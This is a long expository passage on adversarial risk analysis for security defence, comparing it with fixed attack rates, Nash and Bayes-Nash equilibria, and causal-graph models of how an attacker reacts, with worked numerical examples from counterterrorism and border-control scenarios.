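The last three rows all give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but for different reasons. Better intelligence about the attacker's goals would make him fully predictable in the last row, but not in the logit and proportional rows, where his choice is partly random. When both utilities lie between 0 and 1, this form of the logit rule also keeps the probability of an attack between 0.27 and 0.73, however strongly the attacker prefers one option.

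### Does splitting up the question make the answer more precise?

Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that ARA gives more precise attack probabilities than asking an expert for them directly, and they support the claim with a simulation. For the expert, they assume only that an attack is at least as likely without the defence as with it, and treat every pair of probabilities that meets this condition as equally likely. Each probability then has a variance of 1/18, or about 0.056. For ARA, they make similarly vague assumptions about u and the attacker's beliefs, estimate the attack probabilities 10,000 times, and find variances of about 0.000022, which makes ARA appear 2,500 times as precise.

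But this compares an expert's doubt about the attacker with the random noise in a computer simulation, which anyone can shrink by running the simulation for longer. Under those vague assumptions, the exact ARA probabilities are fixed at 2/3 without the defence and 1/3 with it. The estimates vary because each comes from a limited number of draws, here 10,000. A proportion p estimated from N draws has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, which here is (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000 = 0.0000222. The published figures are 0.0000224 and 0.0000222.

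The same flaw undermines another result. Ríos Insua and colleagues conclude that direct judgement can match ARA only if the expert's answers are already confined to between about 0.49 and 0.51. With 100 draws per estimate instead of 10,000, that range would have been 0.40 to 0.60, even for the same expert and attacker.

The important uncertainty is in the choice of distributions. Suppose a second analyst thinks the attacker is fairly content to stay at home, and gives u a Beta(2, 1) distribution, which averages 2/3. If she keeps everything else in the first example the same, the attack probability falls from 0.92 to 0.58 without the defence, and from 0.43 to 0.07 with it. Extra draws will not resolve the two analysts' disagreement. Ekin and colleagues therefore regard p(a | d) as the most contentious input, and recommend repeating the analysis with a range of plausible distributions to see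 how much the defender could lose by choosing wrongly.

A fair way to test precision would be to ask a group of experts for both direct probabilities and the inputs to ARA, then compare how widely the two sets of results vary. This would not show which set was closer to the truth.

Ríos Insua and colleagues also argue, without relying on the simulation, that the question should be split up because smaller questions are easier to answer and make assumptions explicit. Two experts who only give probabilities of 0.92 and 0.58 have little to discuss, but if they know they disagree about how content the attacker is to stay at home, they can look for evidence about it.

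### When there are too many options to try

Removing simulation noise takes little computation in a small problem but a lot in a large one. In another of Ekin and colleagues' examples, a competitor may flood an organisation's website with traffic to knock it offline. The organisation chooses among 40 levels of protection, and the competitor can attack for 0 to 30 days. If the analyst draws 1,000 possible competitors for each level of protection, and simulates 1,000 outcomes for each length of attack, she needs more than 1.2 billion simulated outcomes just to estimate p(a | d).

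*Augmented probability simulation* avoids working through every combination. It treats the decision as another random quantity and draws options and outcomes together, so that each pair appears in proportion to its probability multiplied by its utility. Each option therefore appears in proportion to its expected utility, and the most frequent one is the best. The program starts from some option and outcome, proposes a new option, and simulates an outcome for it. If the new pair has a higher utility, the program always moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new utility divided by the old one. All utilities must be positive for this to work. The program can solve the attacker's problem this way for each possible attacker, and then the defender's.

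Augmented simulation is faster than ordinary simulation only when there are many options. Ekin and colleagues timed both on a problem where each side chooses what proportion of its resources to commit. With 11 options per side, ordinary simulation took 0.007 seconds and augmented simulation took 0.24 seconds. With 101 options per side, ordinary simulation took 13.5 seconds and augmented simulation took 2.5 seconds.

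In the website example, the competitor's predicted reaction changes abruptly with the level of protection. With no protection, or with the lowest level of 5 gigabits per second, the organisation is almost certain that he will attack for the full 30 days. At 10 gigabits, the forecast is split between long and short attacks, because small changes in the organisation's assumptions about him can switch his best option from one to the other. At 15 gigabits, the organisation is convinced that he will not attack at all, so that level is the cheapest effective deterrent and the best choice.

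## Should a defender use these probabilities, fixed attack rates or a game-theoretic equilibrium?

Estimating a separate attack probability for every defence takes effort, and there are two older alternatives. In *probabilistic risk analysis*, which engineers developed for accidents at nuclear reactors, experts estimate the probability of each kind of attack much as they would for a fire or a failed pump. In *equilibrium analysis*, the standard approach of game theory, the analyst assumes that both sides know each other's aims and reason without error, then looks for a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone.

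The choice of method can change the defender's decision. In the first example of the previous section, the attacker strikes an undefended target with probability 0.92 and a defended one with probability 0.43. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.75 without the defence and 0.25 with it, and a successful attack causes the defender a loss of 100. An analyst who assumes a fixed attack rate uses 0.92 in both cases. An equilibrium analyst who treats her average estimates of the attacker's aims and beliefs as facts gets an attack probability of 1 without the defence and 0 with it.

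| Method | Attack probability, undefended | Attack probability, defended | Expected loss, undefended | Expected loss, defended | Most the defence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 0.92 | 0.92 | 69 | 23 | 46 |
| ARA | 0.92 | 0.43 | 69 | 11 | 58 |
| Equilibrium | 1 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |

Every analyst except the one with the fixed rate buys the defence if it costs 50, but only the equilibrium analyst buys it if it costs 65.

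### Attack rates from experts

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk they posed in terrorists' hands. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) describe its method in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Dozens of weapons experts gave probabilities for the steps of an attack, such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and obtaining it. The analysts arranged the steps in an event tree, multiplied the probabilities along each path, and used simulations to estimate the harm.

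A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment at the department's request. In 2008 it advised against using the assessment for any decision until the department had corrected it. The committee's main objection was that the probability of a terrorist's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists watch what the country protects and look for gaps, so the analyst should derive their choices from their aims and the defences they see.

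The committee also found plain mathematical errors and some needless complexity. The department had asked experts for whole distributions over the probability of each event, for example, when the averages of those distributions would have given the same answer. Using averages is safe for chance events but not for the attacker's beliefs, because he picks the option he thinks is best, and a small change in his beliefs can reverse that choice. This is why the equilibrium analyst, who used averages, got an attack probability of 0 instead of 0.43.

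Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, add an analogy with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of aeroplanes as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This is less convincing than the committee's main argument, because any plot described in enough detail has a small probability, and an analyst who adds up the probabilities of all the plots need not understate the total. Her mistake would be to leave those small probabilities unchanged after protecting the targets that had looked more likely.

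The Department of Homeland Security replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. According to Parnell and colleagues, the department's 2008 update made refinements, but nothing in it would have changed the committee's conclusion.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability, whether of an attack or an accident, depends on what the analyst currently knows. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when judging how likely an attack is.

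An expert can give a separate attack probability for each defence, and an event tree that uses these probabilities leads to the same choice of defence as ARA would with the same numbers. The National Research Council accepts that experts could do this but calls it a daunting task, because they would have to account for everything that affects the terrorist's decision. In *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, Reinhardt and Jha attribute the known failures to poor practice. They treat ARA, equilibrium models and simple scoring systems as approximations to a single Bayesian ideal.

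On this reading, the committee and its opponents mainly disagree about whether experts should state attack probabilities directly or compute them from a model of the attacker. Experts have a poor record of forecasting decisions in conflicts, which counts against asking them directly but does not show that they would do better with a model.

### What the attacker knows and the defender does not

Brown and Cox (2011) go further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, arguing that experts often cannot supply useful attack probabilities because the attacker acts on information the experts lack.

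One formula they criticise is common in official practice. It multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that an attack would succeed, and the damage if it does. Suppose an attack on a building would succeed with probability 0.8 on half of all days and 0.2 on the rest, and the attacker strikes on every day when the probability is 0.8 and only on those days. He attacks on half of all days, and the average probability of success across all days is 0.5, so using that average gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 expected successes a day. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The formula is correct if the probability of success covers only the days on which he attacks, but the analyst can't work out that probability without knowing how he chooses those days.

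Past success rates can mislead her in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent records of two types of attack and divide them by the skill of the attackers, which the defender does not know:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

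The defender sees only the bottom row, concludes that A is the greater danger, and strengthens her defences against it. If all the attackers then switch to B, 49% of attacks succeed, up from 29%. She expected the rate to fall to 11%, because B looked hard when the elite seldom tried it, but B is easier than A for both groups. This is the confounding described earlier, with the attackers' skill as the hidden common cause. ARA does not prevent this error unless the defender suspects that there are two groups.

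In Brown and Cox's other main example, an attacker can investigate before he acts. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the plans to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. The attacker cares only about whether his plan succeeds, so these measures do not affect his choice.

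Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and uses it. Otherwise he uses plan A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. An analyst who ignores this predicts plan B and puts everything into defending against it, which saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Light protection against both plans is better, because it saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000.

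If he can't investigate, light protection saves only 480,000 lives, while heavy protection against B still saves 540,000, so the right defence depends on whether he can investigate. For such cases, Brown and Cox recommend *robust* decisions, in which the defender picks the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. The worst case for either defence is an attacker who can investigate. He would kill 180,000 people on average under heavy protection against B and 144,000 under light protection of both, so she should lightly protect both.

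An ARA analyst would instead estimate the probability q that the attacker can investigate. Light protection saves 480,000 + 96,000q lives on average, which exceeds 540,000 only if q is above 0.625. If she thinks q is about 0.1, the robust choice saves about 50,000 fewer lives on average than the alternative. But if she has no idea what q is, she may well prefer the robust choice.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can investigate both plans and stays at home when neither would work. They conclude that this case carries the lowest risk for the defender. It does have the fewest attacks, but not the fewest successful ones. By their own numbers, research raises the probability of a successful attack from 0.60, when he can't investigate either plan, to 0.72, when he can investigate B alone or both plans.

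Publishing an analysis can also change which attack the attacker chooses. A defender might publish a list of five possible attacks, ranked by likelihood. If the attacker reads it and always carries out the third, any ranking she publishes will be wrong. If he is unsure of his chances and carries out whichever attack she ranks as most likely to succeed, any ranking will be right, even a random one. ARA has the same problem if the attacker can read the analysis as well as see the defence.

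*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox's reply to Ezell, argues that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. That is true of what the attacker actually found, but to work out an attack probability, the defender only needs to list what he might have found and how likely each finding is. The 0.6 and 0.4 in Brown and Cox's own example were worked out this way. Their objection is strongest where she cannot make the list, as with the hidden elite.

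### The case for equilibrium

An equilibrium can protect a defender who does not trust her own predictions. Suppose she has one guard for two sites, and the attacker must choose a site without knowing where the guard is. An attack fails if the site is guarded. Otherwise it destroys everything there, which is worth 3 at site X and 1 at site Y. The attacker wants to maximise the loss, and the defender wants to minimise it.

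If she guards X with probability g, he can expect to destroy 3(1 − g) by attacking X and g by attacking Y. These are equal when g is 3/4, and her expected loss is then 0.75 whichever site he attacks, even if he knows g. If he attacks X with probability 1/4, her expected loss is the same whichever site she guards. This pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*, since neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

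The guarantee depends on the defender knowing what the sites are worth to the attacker and on one side's loss being the other's gain. Banks and colleagues doubt that defenders usually know this much. Attackers hide their aims, so it is often unrealistic to assume that both sides know those aims and know that the other side knows them. In experiments, people often do not behave as game theory prescribes. Some games also have several equilibria, and each side may act on a different one. Banks and colleagues grant that none of these criticisms is decisive and that game theorists have worked hard to answer them.

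They also say that equilibrium solutions tend to be pessimistic and expensive, because they assume the attacker will do the most damaging thing he can. But equilibrium solutions need not be pessimistic when the attacker has aims of his own. In the comparison that opened this section, the equilibrium analyst expected no attacks on a defended target, a more optimistic forecast than the ARA one.

### The quarrel between Kadane and Larkey and Harsanyi

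Kadane and Larkey challenged the reliance on equilibria in 1982, arguing that a Bayesian can assign a probability to an opponent's move as to anything else. If the defender of the two sites believes the attacker will choose X with probability 0.5, guarding X gives an expected loss of 0.5 and guarding Y a loss of 1.5. Given that belief, she should guard X rather than use the equilibrium mixture, which gives an expected loss of 0.75.

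They also wanted to separate how players ought to behave from how players do behave, because they thought game theorists often confused the two questions. To decide how she ought to act, the defender needs to forecast what the attacker will actually do.

John Harsanyi objects in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this ignores evidence of the players' rationality, and the two sites also illustrate his point. A rational attacker who expects her to guard X will attack Y, where he destroys 1. But if she expects that, she will guard Y, and he would do better to attack X. If both follow this reasoning to the end, the only probability she can consistently give to an attack on X is 1/4.

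Kadane and Larkey showed that once the defender has a probability for each of the attacker's moves, she should maximise her expected utility and needs no equilibrium to do it. Their argument leaves open where the probabilities come from. Harsanyi showed that any knowledge she has of the attacker's rationality is evidence, which her probabilities should reflect. He did not show that the attacker is rational or expects her to be. He claimed only that game theory can still help players form reasonable expectations when they do not expect complete rationality.

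ARA uses both points, since the defender's own probabilities come from a model of the attacker's reasoning. Repetition may also bring a real contest closer to Harsanyi's picture. Banks and colleagues note that play can converge on a Nash equilibrium if each player keeps predicting the other from past moves and choosing the best response. But this takes very many rounds, and a defender may see only a few attacks.

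### When the methods choose the same defence

Equilibrium analysis can allow for uncertainty about the attacker's aims. In 1967, Harsanyi proposed giving each player a *type*, known only to that player, which determines the player's utilities and beliefs. Both players start from the same probabilities for the types, called a common prior, and each knows that the other does. In a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, each type of each player makes its best choice given how the other player's types choose.

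Banks and colleagues prove that this leads to the same defence as ARA in the sequential game, where the attacker sees the defence before he chooses. Let π(τ) be the prior probability of an attacker of type τ, and a*(d, τ) the best option for that type once he has seen defence d. Write ψ_D(d, a) for the value to the defender of defence d if he chooses option a. The Bayes-Nash defence is the one with the highest value of

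Σ_τ π(τ) × ψ_D(d, a*(d, τ))

Now group together all the types who choose the same option. The total prior probability of the types who choose a after seeing d is simply p(a | d), so the sum becomes

Σₐ p(a | d) × ψ_D(d, a)

This is the ARA formula from the previous section. The five invented attackers in that section's table can serve as five types, each with a prior probability of 1/5. Two of them attack a defended target, so the attack probability is 2/5 whether we call them types or draws.

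The common prior is unnecessary here because the attacker sees the defence, so he need not predict it, and only the defender uses the probabilities of his types. However, the proof requires her to model the attacker as maximising expected utility. An attacker who acts from habit is easy to model in ARA but not in a standard Bayesian game.

If the attacker cannot see the defence, the two methods can disagree, because his choice depends on what he expects the defender to do. In the game with two sites, he attacks X if he thinks the probability that she guards it is below 3/4. If she believes his estimate of that probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, she predicts that he will attack X with probability 1/2, and under ARA she should guard X with certainty.

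If she instead believes that his estimate lies between 0.7 and 1, he attacks X with probability 1/6. Guarding X then has an expected loss of 5/6 and guarding Y a loss of 1/2, so under ARA she guards Y, the less valuable site. This is better than the loss of 0.75 that the equilibrium guarantees if her belief is right, but she loses 3 if it is wrong and he attacks X. The choice of site changed after a small change in her belief about his estimate, which is a good reason to check the ARA choice against the equilibrium when she has little evidence about what he expects.

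### Can ARA recommend a plainly inferior defence?

One defence *dominates* another if it is at least as good for the defender whatever the attacker does, and better against at least one of his options. Game theorists regard choosing a dominated option as irrational. Banks and colleagues report that a defender who uses ARA never chooses a dominated defence if the attacker moves without seeing her choice and she gives each of his options a positive probability.

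If defence e dominated the chosen defence d, e would give the defender higher utility for at least one of the attacker's options and no lower utility for any other. With a positive probability on every option, e would then have a higher expected utility than d, so ARA would not have chosen d. The probabilities must be positive because a defender who is certain that nobody will attack Y expects the same utility with a free lock on Y as without one.

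The defender can still rule out some of the attacker's options. Banks and colleagues show that if, whatever the defender does, the attacker's worst possible result from one option is better than his best possible result from another, ARA gives the inferior option a probability of zero. She can then drop that option, look for defences that are dominated against the remaining options, and repeat. This is one way for ARA to use the information about rationality that Harsanyi did not want to discard.

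The result does not directly apply when the attacker can see the defence. Suppose a firm can spend 5 on a visible promise to prosecute every burglar, and prosecution recovers none of the 100 that a burglary costs. For any given action by the burglar, the firm is 5 better off without the promise, so doing nothing dominates it. If the promise lowers the probability of a burglary from 0.9 to 0.4, however, the firm's expected loss falls from 90 to 45, including the 5 spent on the promise. A firm using ARA would rightly choose the promise, because comparing defences with the burglar's action held fixed ignores deterrence.

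### What each method asks of the defender

All the methods require the defender's own utilities and her probabilities for the outcome of each attack. They differ in what else she must supply:

| Method | What she must judge about the attacker | What she assumes about him |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack rates | One probability for each option | The defence does not change his choice |
| Nash equilibrium | His exact utilities and beliefs | He reasons without error, and both sides know the inputs that matter to them |
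| Bayes-Nash equilibrium | A probability for each of his types | Each type chooses its best option, and both sides share the prior |
| ARA | Distributions over his utilities and beliefs, and over what he expects her to do if he can't see the defence | Whatever model of his reasoning she finds plausible |

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies event trees, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams, decision trees, game theory and combinations of these to the problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Merrick and Parnell found that judging the distribution of the attacker's decisions is complex, especially when he adapts to the defence. ARA and a related approach, intelligent adversary risk analysis, help to break this judgement into parts and show how the risk shifts when the defender acts.

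*Intelligent adversary risk analysis* (2010) sets out that related approach for bioterrorism. The defender invests before an attack, the attacker then decides how to act, and the defender responds afterwards. Chance affects whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. An analyst can compare the risk with and without each investment, a comparison for which the 2006 assessment was poorly suited. The paper's example uses made-up data, and the container study is also illustrative. Both support modelling the attacker's decision when he can respond to a defence, but they can't establish whether the resulting probabilities are accurate.

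## How is the attacker's reaction built into a causal graph?

ARA produces an attack probability for each defence, but the graph of an idle system cannot represent these probabilities. In Ramiah and colleagues' method, the defender first adds to the graph everything that could shape the attacker's reaction, then removes whatever a rational attacker would ignore, and finally uses ARA to work out the probabilities she still needs.

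### Adding what the attacker learns, wants and can do

In the idle version of the border story, the enemy sends an agent with probability p_Z. The agent tries port 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, and the police there catch him with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The border force is considering checks that would raise p₁ to 1, and thinks the agent may hear about them while he is waiting outside a port.

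Ramiah and colleagues write K for what the attacker learns, U for his utility function, which expresses his intent, and C for his capabilities. K adds a split to the tree between agents who hear about the checks and agents who do not. On both branches, the probabilities that the agent waits outside each port are the same as before, because the news comes too late to affect where he is. The two points where the tree divides by port therefore share a colour. If he could hear the news before travelling, those points would need separate probabilities.

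C adds a split for an agent who hears the news outside port 1. He reaches port 2 with probability q₁₂, reaches port 3 with probability q₁₃, and otherwise gives up or cannot reach either.

U does not need to be split here, because the force assumes that the enemy's only aim is to get his agent in undetected. A defender who was unsure of the attacker's aims would put them near the root of the tree or, in a Bayesian network, in a node with no parents. Ramiah and colleagues assume that the defender's measure does not change what the attacker wants or, in the short term, what he can do. A measure that enraged him or destroyed his equipment would require a more complex graph.

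The enlarged model has these factors:

| Factor | If the force does nothing | With the checks | Basis for the value with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy sends an agent | p_Z | p_Z | Copied |
| The agent hears about the checks | 0 | p_k | Judgement about his sources |
| Port he waits outside | q₁, q₂, q₃ | q₁, q₂, q₃ | Copied |
| Where he goes if he hears outside port 1 | Never used | q₁₂, q₁₃ | A model of his aims and capabilities |
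| Police catch him at port 1 | p₁ | 1 | Design of the checks |
| Police catch him at ports 2 and 3 | p₂, p₃ | p₂, p₃ | Copied |

Multiplying along each path and adding up the paths that end in capture gives

P(caught | checks) = p_Z × [q₁(1 − p_k) + q₁p_k(q₁₂p₂ + q₁₃p₃) + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃]

The first term in the brackets covers agents who walk into the checks unaware, and the second covers those who hear about them and go elsewhere. The force cares only about catching the agent, so this probability is also the expected utility of the checks. (The published version of the formula applies p_Z to only one of its terms, and the list of changed factors that goes with it leaves out port 1.)

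The graph's required size depends on which measures the force is considering. If the force were also considering tightening security at port 2 or port 3, the graph would need further splits for what an agent waiting there would do when he heard about the change.

### Why the idle model has to reappear

If the force does nothing, the agent has nothing to hear about, so p_k is 0 and the police at port 1 catch him with probability p₁ as before. The switching terms become 0, and the formula reduces to p_Z × (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃), which is the idle model. Statisticians call the idle model a *margin* of the larger one, meaning what is left after summing over the variables that the idle model does not distinguish.

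The enlarged model and the idle model have to give the same forecast for doing nothing, because they describe the same undisturbed system. If the forecasts differed, the apparent benefit of the checks would come partly from redrawing the graph. In their 2025 paper on plots, Ramiah and colleagues therefore tell the defender to compare the two models' predictions before she goes any further.

At the border the two agree automatically, because K has no effect until there is a measure to discover. This isn't automatic for intent, which usually influences behaviour in the idle system too. Suppose the force's records show that half of all agents choose port 1, and it now estimates that 40% of agents are bold and 60% cautious. If bold agents choose port 1 with probability 0.8, cautious ones must choose it with probability 0.3, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. An analyst who entered 0.5 for the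 cautious agents would inadvertently raise the overall share to 0.62.

Other combinations fit the records equally well. Bold and cautious agents might both choose port 1 half the time, in which case 40% of the agents waiting there are bold, compared with 64% under the first combination. If bold agents try another port when they hear about the checks and cautious ones go home, the two models predict very different amounts of switching. The force can use records of the idle system to rule out enlarged models that don't fit them, but it needs intelligence about the enemy to choose between the models that do.

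### Removing what a rational attacker would ignore

The enlarged graph may contain more than the defender needs. An enemy who cares only about getting an agent in undetected gains nothing by holding the agent back, so the enemy will certainly send one. Ramiah and colleagues therefore set p_Z, the probability of sending an agent, to 1 and drop the split between sending and not sending from the graph.

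This step can clash with the previous one. A force that began with a p_Z of 0.8 no longer recovers its idle model, so either the 0.8 or the assumption about the enemy's aim has to go. Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a defender who still thinks he might hold back has probably misjudged what he wants, and they offer a utility function with a second aim:

U = ρ × (1 if the agent gets in undetected) + (1 − ρ) × (1 if the police do not capture him)

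Going home is then worth 1 − ρ. Trying a port where the police catch him with probability p is worth 1 − p, because he achieves both aims if he gets through and neither if he is caught. He tries only if p is less than ρ. If the police at port 2 catch 40% of those who try, an agent who can get there will try if ρ is 0.5 and go home if ρ is 0.3. With this utility function, the force has to keep the full graph.

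The defender can also shrink the graph by assuming what Ramiah and colleagues call *adversarial parsimony*. Suppose two reactions to a measure have the same expected utility for the attacker, but one depends on only some of the features that the other does. The defender believes the attacker will prefer that one.

For example, an agent might hear about the checks at port 1 while waiting outside port 2. The checks do not affect his chances at port 2 and only worsen an option he has already passed over. He cannot gain by making his plan depend on the news, so he ignores it, and the graph needs no switching at ports 2 and 3. This assumes that he learns only about port 1 from the news. The 2025 paper also considers an attacker who takes a measure as a sign that the defender knows about his plot, and such an attacker might turn back from any port.

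The idea goes back to 1996, when Smith and Allard argued that an opponent who bases his decisions on needless information gives the other side something to exploit. In *Plausible Bayesian Games*, published the same year, Smith used parsimony to simplify influence diagrams of games. Thwaites and Smith extended the method to chain event graphs in 2017. They divide what a player knows before a decision into a required part R and a superfluous part S. The player can ignore S because it gives no further information about the player's utility once we know R and the decision.

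Their example is the contest between a government department and the provider of a radicalising website. It unfolds in eight steps, each with two possibilities:

1. A vulnerable person posts on the site or contacts a radical group through it.
2. The provider contacts the person or the group.
3. The department approaches the person posing as a sympathiser, or shuts the site down.
4. The person realises that someone is watching, or does not.
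5. The group cuts off the provider or cooperates more closely.
6. The provider posts false information, posing either as the person or as a sympathiser.
7. The department arrests the person or does not.
8. The person tells the department that the information is false, or does not.

The full tree has 255 branching points. Thwaites and Smith simplify it by working backwards from the end, merging decision points with identical futures and deleting any point whose branches all lead to the same place.

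If the group cuts off the provider, nothing that happens afterwards changes either side's utility, so the last three steps disappear from that part of the tree. If the group cooperates, the department needs to know only which false post the provider made to decide on an arrest, so 32 of its decision points merge into two. The provider's 16 remaining decision points about the post merge into one. The person's first move and whether the person noticed the surveillance don't matter to either side. The final graph has 14 branching points.

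Thwaites and Smith simplify the graph from the provider's side, using his estimate of the department's utilities. The department might have other utilities and so simplify the same graph differently. In the border story, the force likewise drops p_Z because of what it believes about the enemy's aims, and an enemy with other aims would keep p_Z. Unless the force is right about those aims, it can expect the enemy to share only the unsimplified graph.

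Parsimony can also fail when two reactions are equally good for the attacker but very different for the defender. For example, an agent outside port 1 may have heard about the checks, be unable to reach another port, and care only about getting in undetected. Going home and walking into certain capture are then both worth 0 to him. Parsimony, if anything, favours walking in, because he can do that while ignoring the news. Ramiah and colleagues assume that he gives up, which is much more sensible, but this follows from their model only if he puts some weight on avoiding capture.

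An opponent can sometimes exploit a simple rule. In the game with one guard and two sites, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to choose at random between sites that offer him the same expected gain. A parsimonious attacker would always attack the same site, and a defender who expected this would guard it. A simple rule does no harm at the border, because the agent acts after the force has committed itself, but in a contest with many rounds the attacker has good reason to be unpredictable.

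### Working out where he will go

The force cannot get q₁₂ and q₁₃ from the idle system, so it works them out using ARA, from the agent's point of view.

Suppose he thinks he would reach port 2 in time with probability 0.6 and port 3 with probability 0.5, and he knows the police catch 40% of agents at port 2 and 70% at port 3. Heading for port 2 gives him a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance of getting in, and port 3 gives him 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so he chooses port 2. The force does not know his estimates, so it draws many values he might have in mind and repeats the comparison for each. If he heads for port 2 in 80% of the draws, and the force itself thinks he would get there with probability 0.6, then q₁₂ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

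The published rule for this choice contains an error. It has the attacker maximise q₁₂p₂ + q₁₃p₃, but p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the police catch him, so he should maximise q₁₂(1 − p₂) + q₁₃(1 − p₃). With the numbers above, the published rule gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for port 2 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for port 3, so it predicts that he will choose port 3, where he is much less likely to get in. The error doesn't affect the structure of the graph, but an analyst who copied the rule could predict the wrong port.

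### Does the attacker have to share the graph?

In this calculation, the agent sees the same options as the force and the same chain of events leading from each. Ramiah and colleagues assume this explicitly. The defender's beliefs about what would happen under every measure fit a single causal graph, which she believes is common knowledge between her and the attacker. They share the graph's variables, arrows and colours, but the attacker's numbers may differ from hers.

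If the defender and the attacker share a graph, the defender has far fewer probabilities to guess. For a problem with ten yes-or-no variables, she would otherwise need 1,023 probabilities to describe the attacker's beliefs fully. If no variable in the shared graph has more than two parents, she needs at most 35.

She can fill in many of those probabilities easily. For physical facts, such as how long a journey takes, she can often assume his probabilities match hers. Other things are certain to him, because he knows his own aims, capabilities and information. She then has to estimate only a short list of his remaining beliefs.

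It is unclear whether the enemy would know the police's success rates, p₂ and p₃. Ramiah and colleagues think it plausible that he does, because he can learn them by sampling. But when they extend the example to an enemy who sends agents day after day, they assume that he does not find out whether the police have detected them until the period is over, so he would have no results to learn from during that period.

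They argue for the shared graph on the grounds that if the defender's graph is causal, meaning it really describes how the world works, other intelligent people should accept it too, including her enemy. In the 2025 paper they write that a causal framework "must entail" this, but they also call the step a "causal leap of faith".

Both papers cite the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who in 1965 proposed nine considerations for judging whether one thing causes another. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* explains that Hill did not intend them as "hard and fast rules". One of them, consistency, is whether different kinds of study reach similar results. Such agreement is evidence that a causal claim is true, but an opponent who has never seen the studies may not believe it.

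The force's causal graph can be correct and still fail to predict an attacker who has false beliefs. Suppose the force has hidden scanners at some ports and happens to park patrol cars at the same ones. The scanners catch agents and the cars make no difference, so the force's graph has no arrow from cars to captures. But the enemy has lost several agents at ports with patrol cars and believes the cars are to blame. The force then moves the cars from port 2 to port 3 to make room for building work. The enemy would not react if he shared the force's graph, but he thinks port 2 is now safer and starts sending agents there, which takes the force by surprise.

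Such mistakes are common. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews research on people who act on incomplete or mistaken causal models. One example is a voter who sees interest rates and prices rising together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight. Experience does not always correct these errors. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) notes that when people are modelled as persistently holding a wrong model of the world, their beliefs often fail to converge to the truth. It also cites psychologists who argue that people hold a single causal hypothesis and revise it in small steps. An attacker who learns this way could take a long time to arrive at the defender's graph.

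Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt that any agent, human or artificial, who generalises well across a range of changed circumstances must have learned a causal model of the relevant variables, at least implicitly. An enemy who has kept succeeding as defences changed therefore probably understands those defences fairly well. The defender can infer little from this about a group planning its first attack, and a successful enemy may also understand things that she does not.

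The attacker may know of another way in, for example. Ramiah and colleagues concede that their graph fails if the enemy can use a fourth port that the force has not thought of. An agent who hears about the checks would then go to that port, but the graph gives this reaction a probability of zero. The argument from intelligence is weak here, because a cleverer opponent is more likely to have found a route missing from the defender's graph. The defender could add a branch for "some other way in" and give it a small probability, much as Wang adds an attribute for aims that the defender has overlooked. But they would still not share the whole graph, because the enemy knows what the other way in is and she doesn't.

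The assumption also conflicts with the aims of ARA, since Rios and Rios Insua list "full and common knowledge" among the unrealistic assumptions of game theory that ARA is meant to avoid. Ramiah and colleagues bring part of that assumption back, and they acknowledge that this is strong and unusual in ARA. Their version is much weaker than full common knowledge, since the attacker's utilities and most of his probabilities can remain unknown. Thwaites and Smith, who also assume that only the structure is common knowledge, dispute Banks's view that game theory needs more than that. The structure still includes some information about probabilities, because an attacker who shares the colours agrees with the defender about which probabilities are equal.

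At the border, the force could assume less than common knowledge, which would require the enemy to know the graph, know that the force knows it, and so on without end. An agent who has heard about the checks only has to choose a port, without working out what the force believes. The force therefore only needs to believe that he reasons with this graph.

The force could even do without that belief and assign probabilities to several graphs the enemy might have in mind. In the patrol car example, it might put a probability of 0.7 on an enemy who ignores the cars and 0.3 on one who avoids them, predict how each would react, and average the results. This fits the spirit of ARA better but takes more work, because the force has to guess the enemy's numbers on each graph separately. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) studies how to infer a person's causal model from their choices, which could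 help set the probabilities if the enemy has made enough choices to study.

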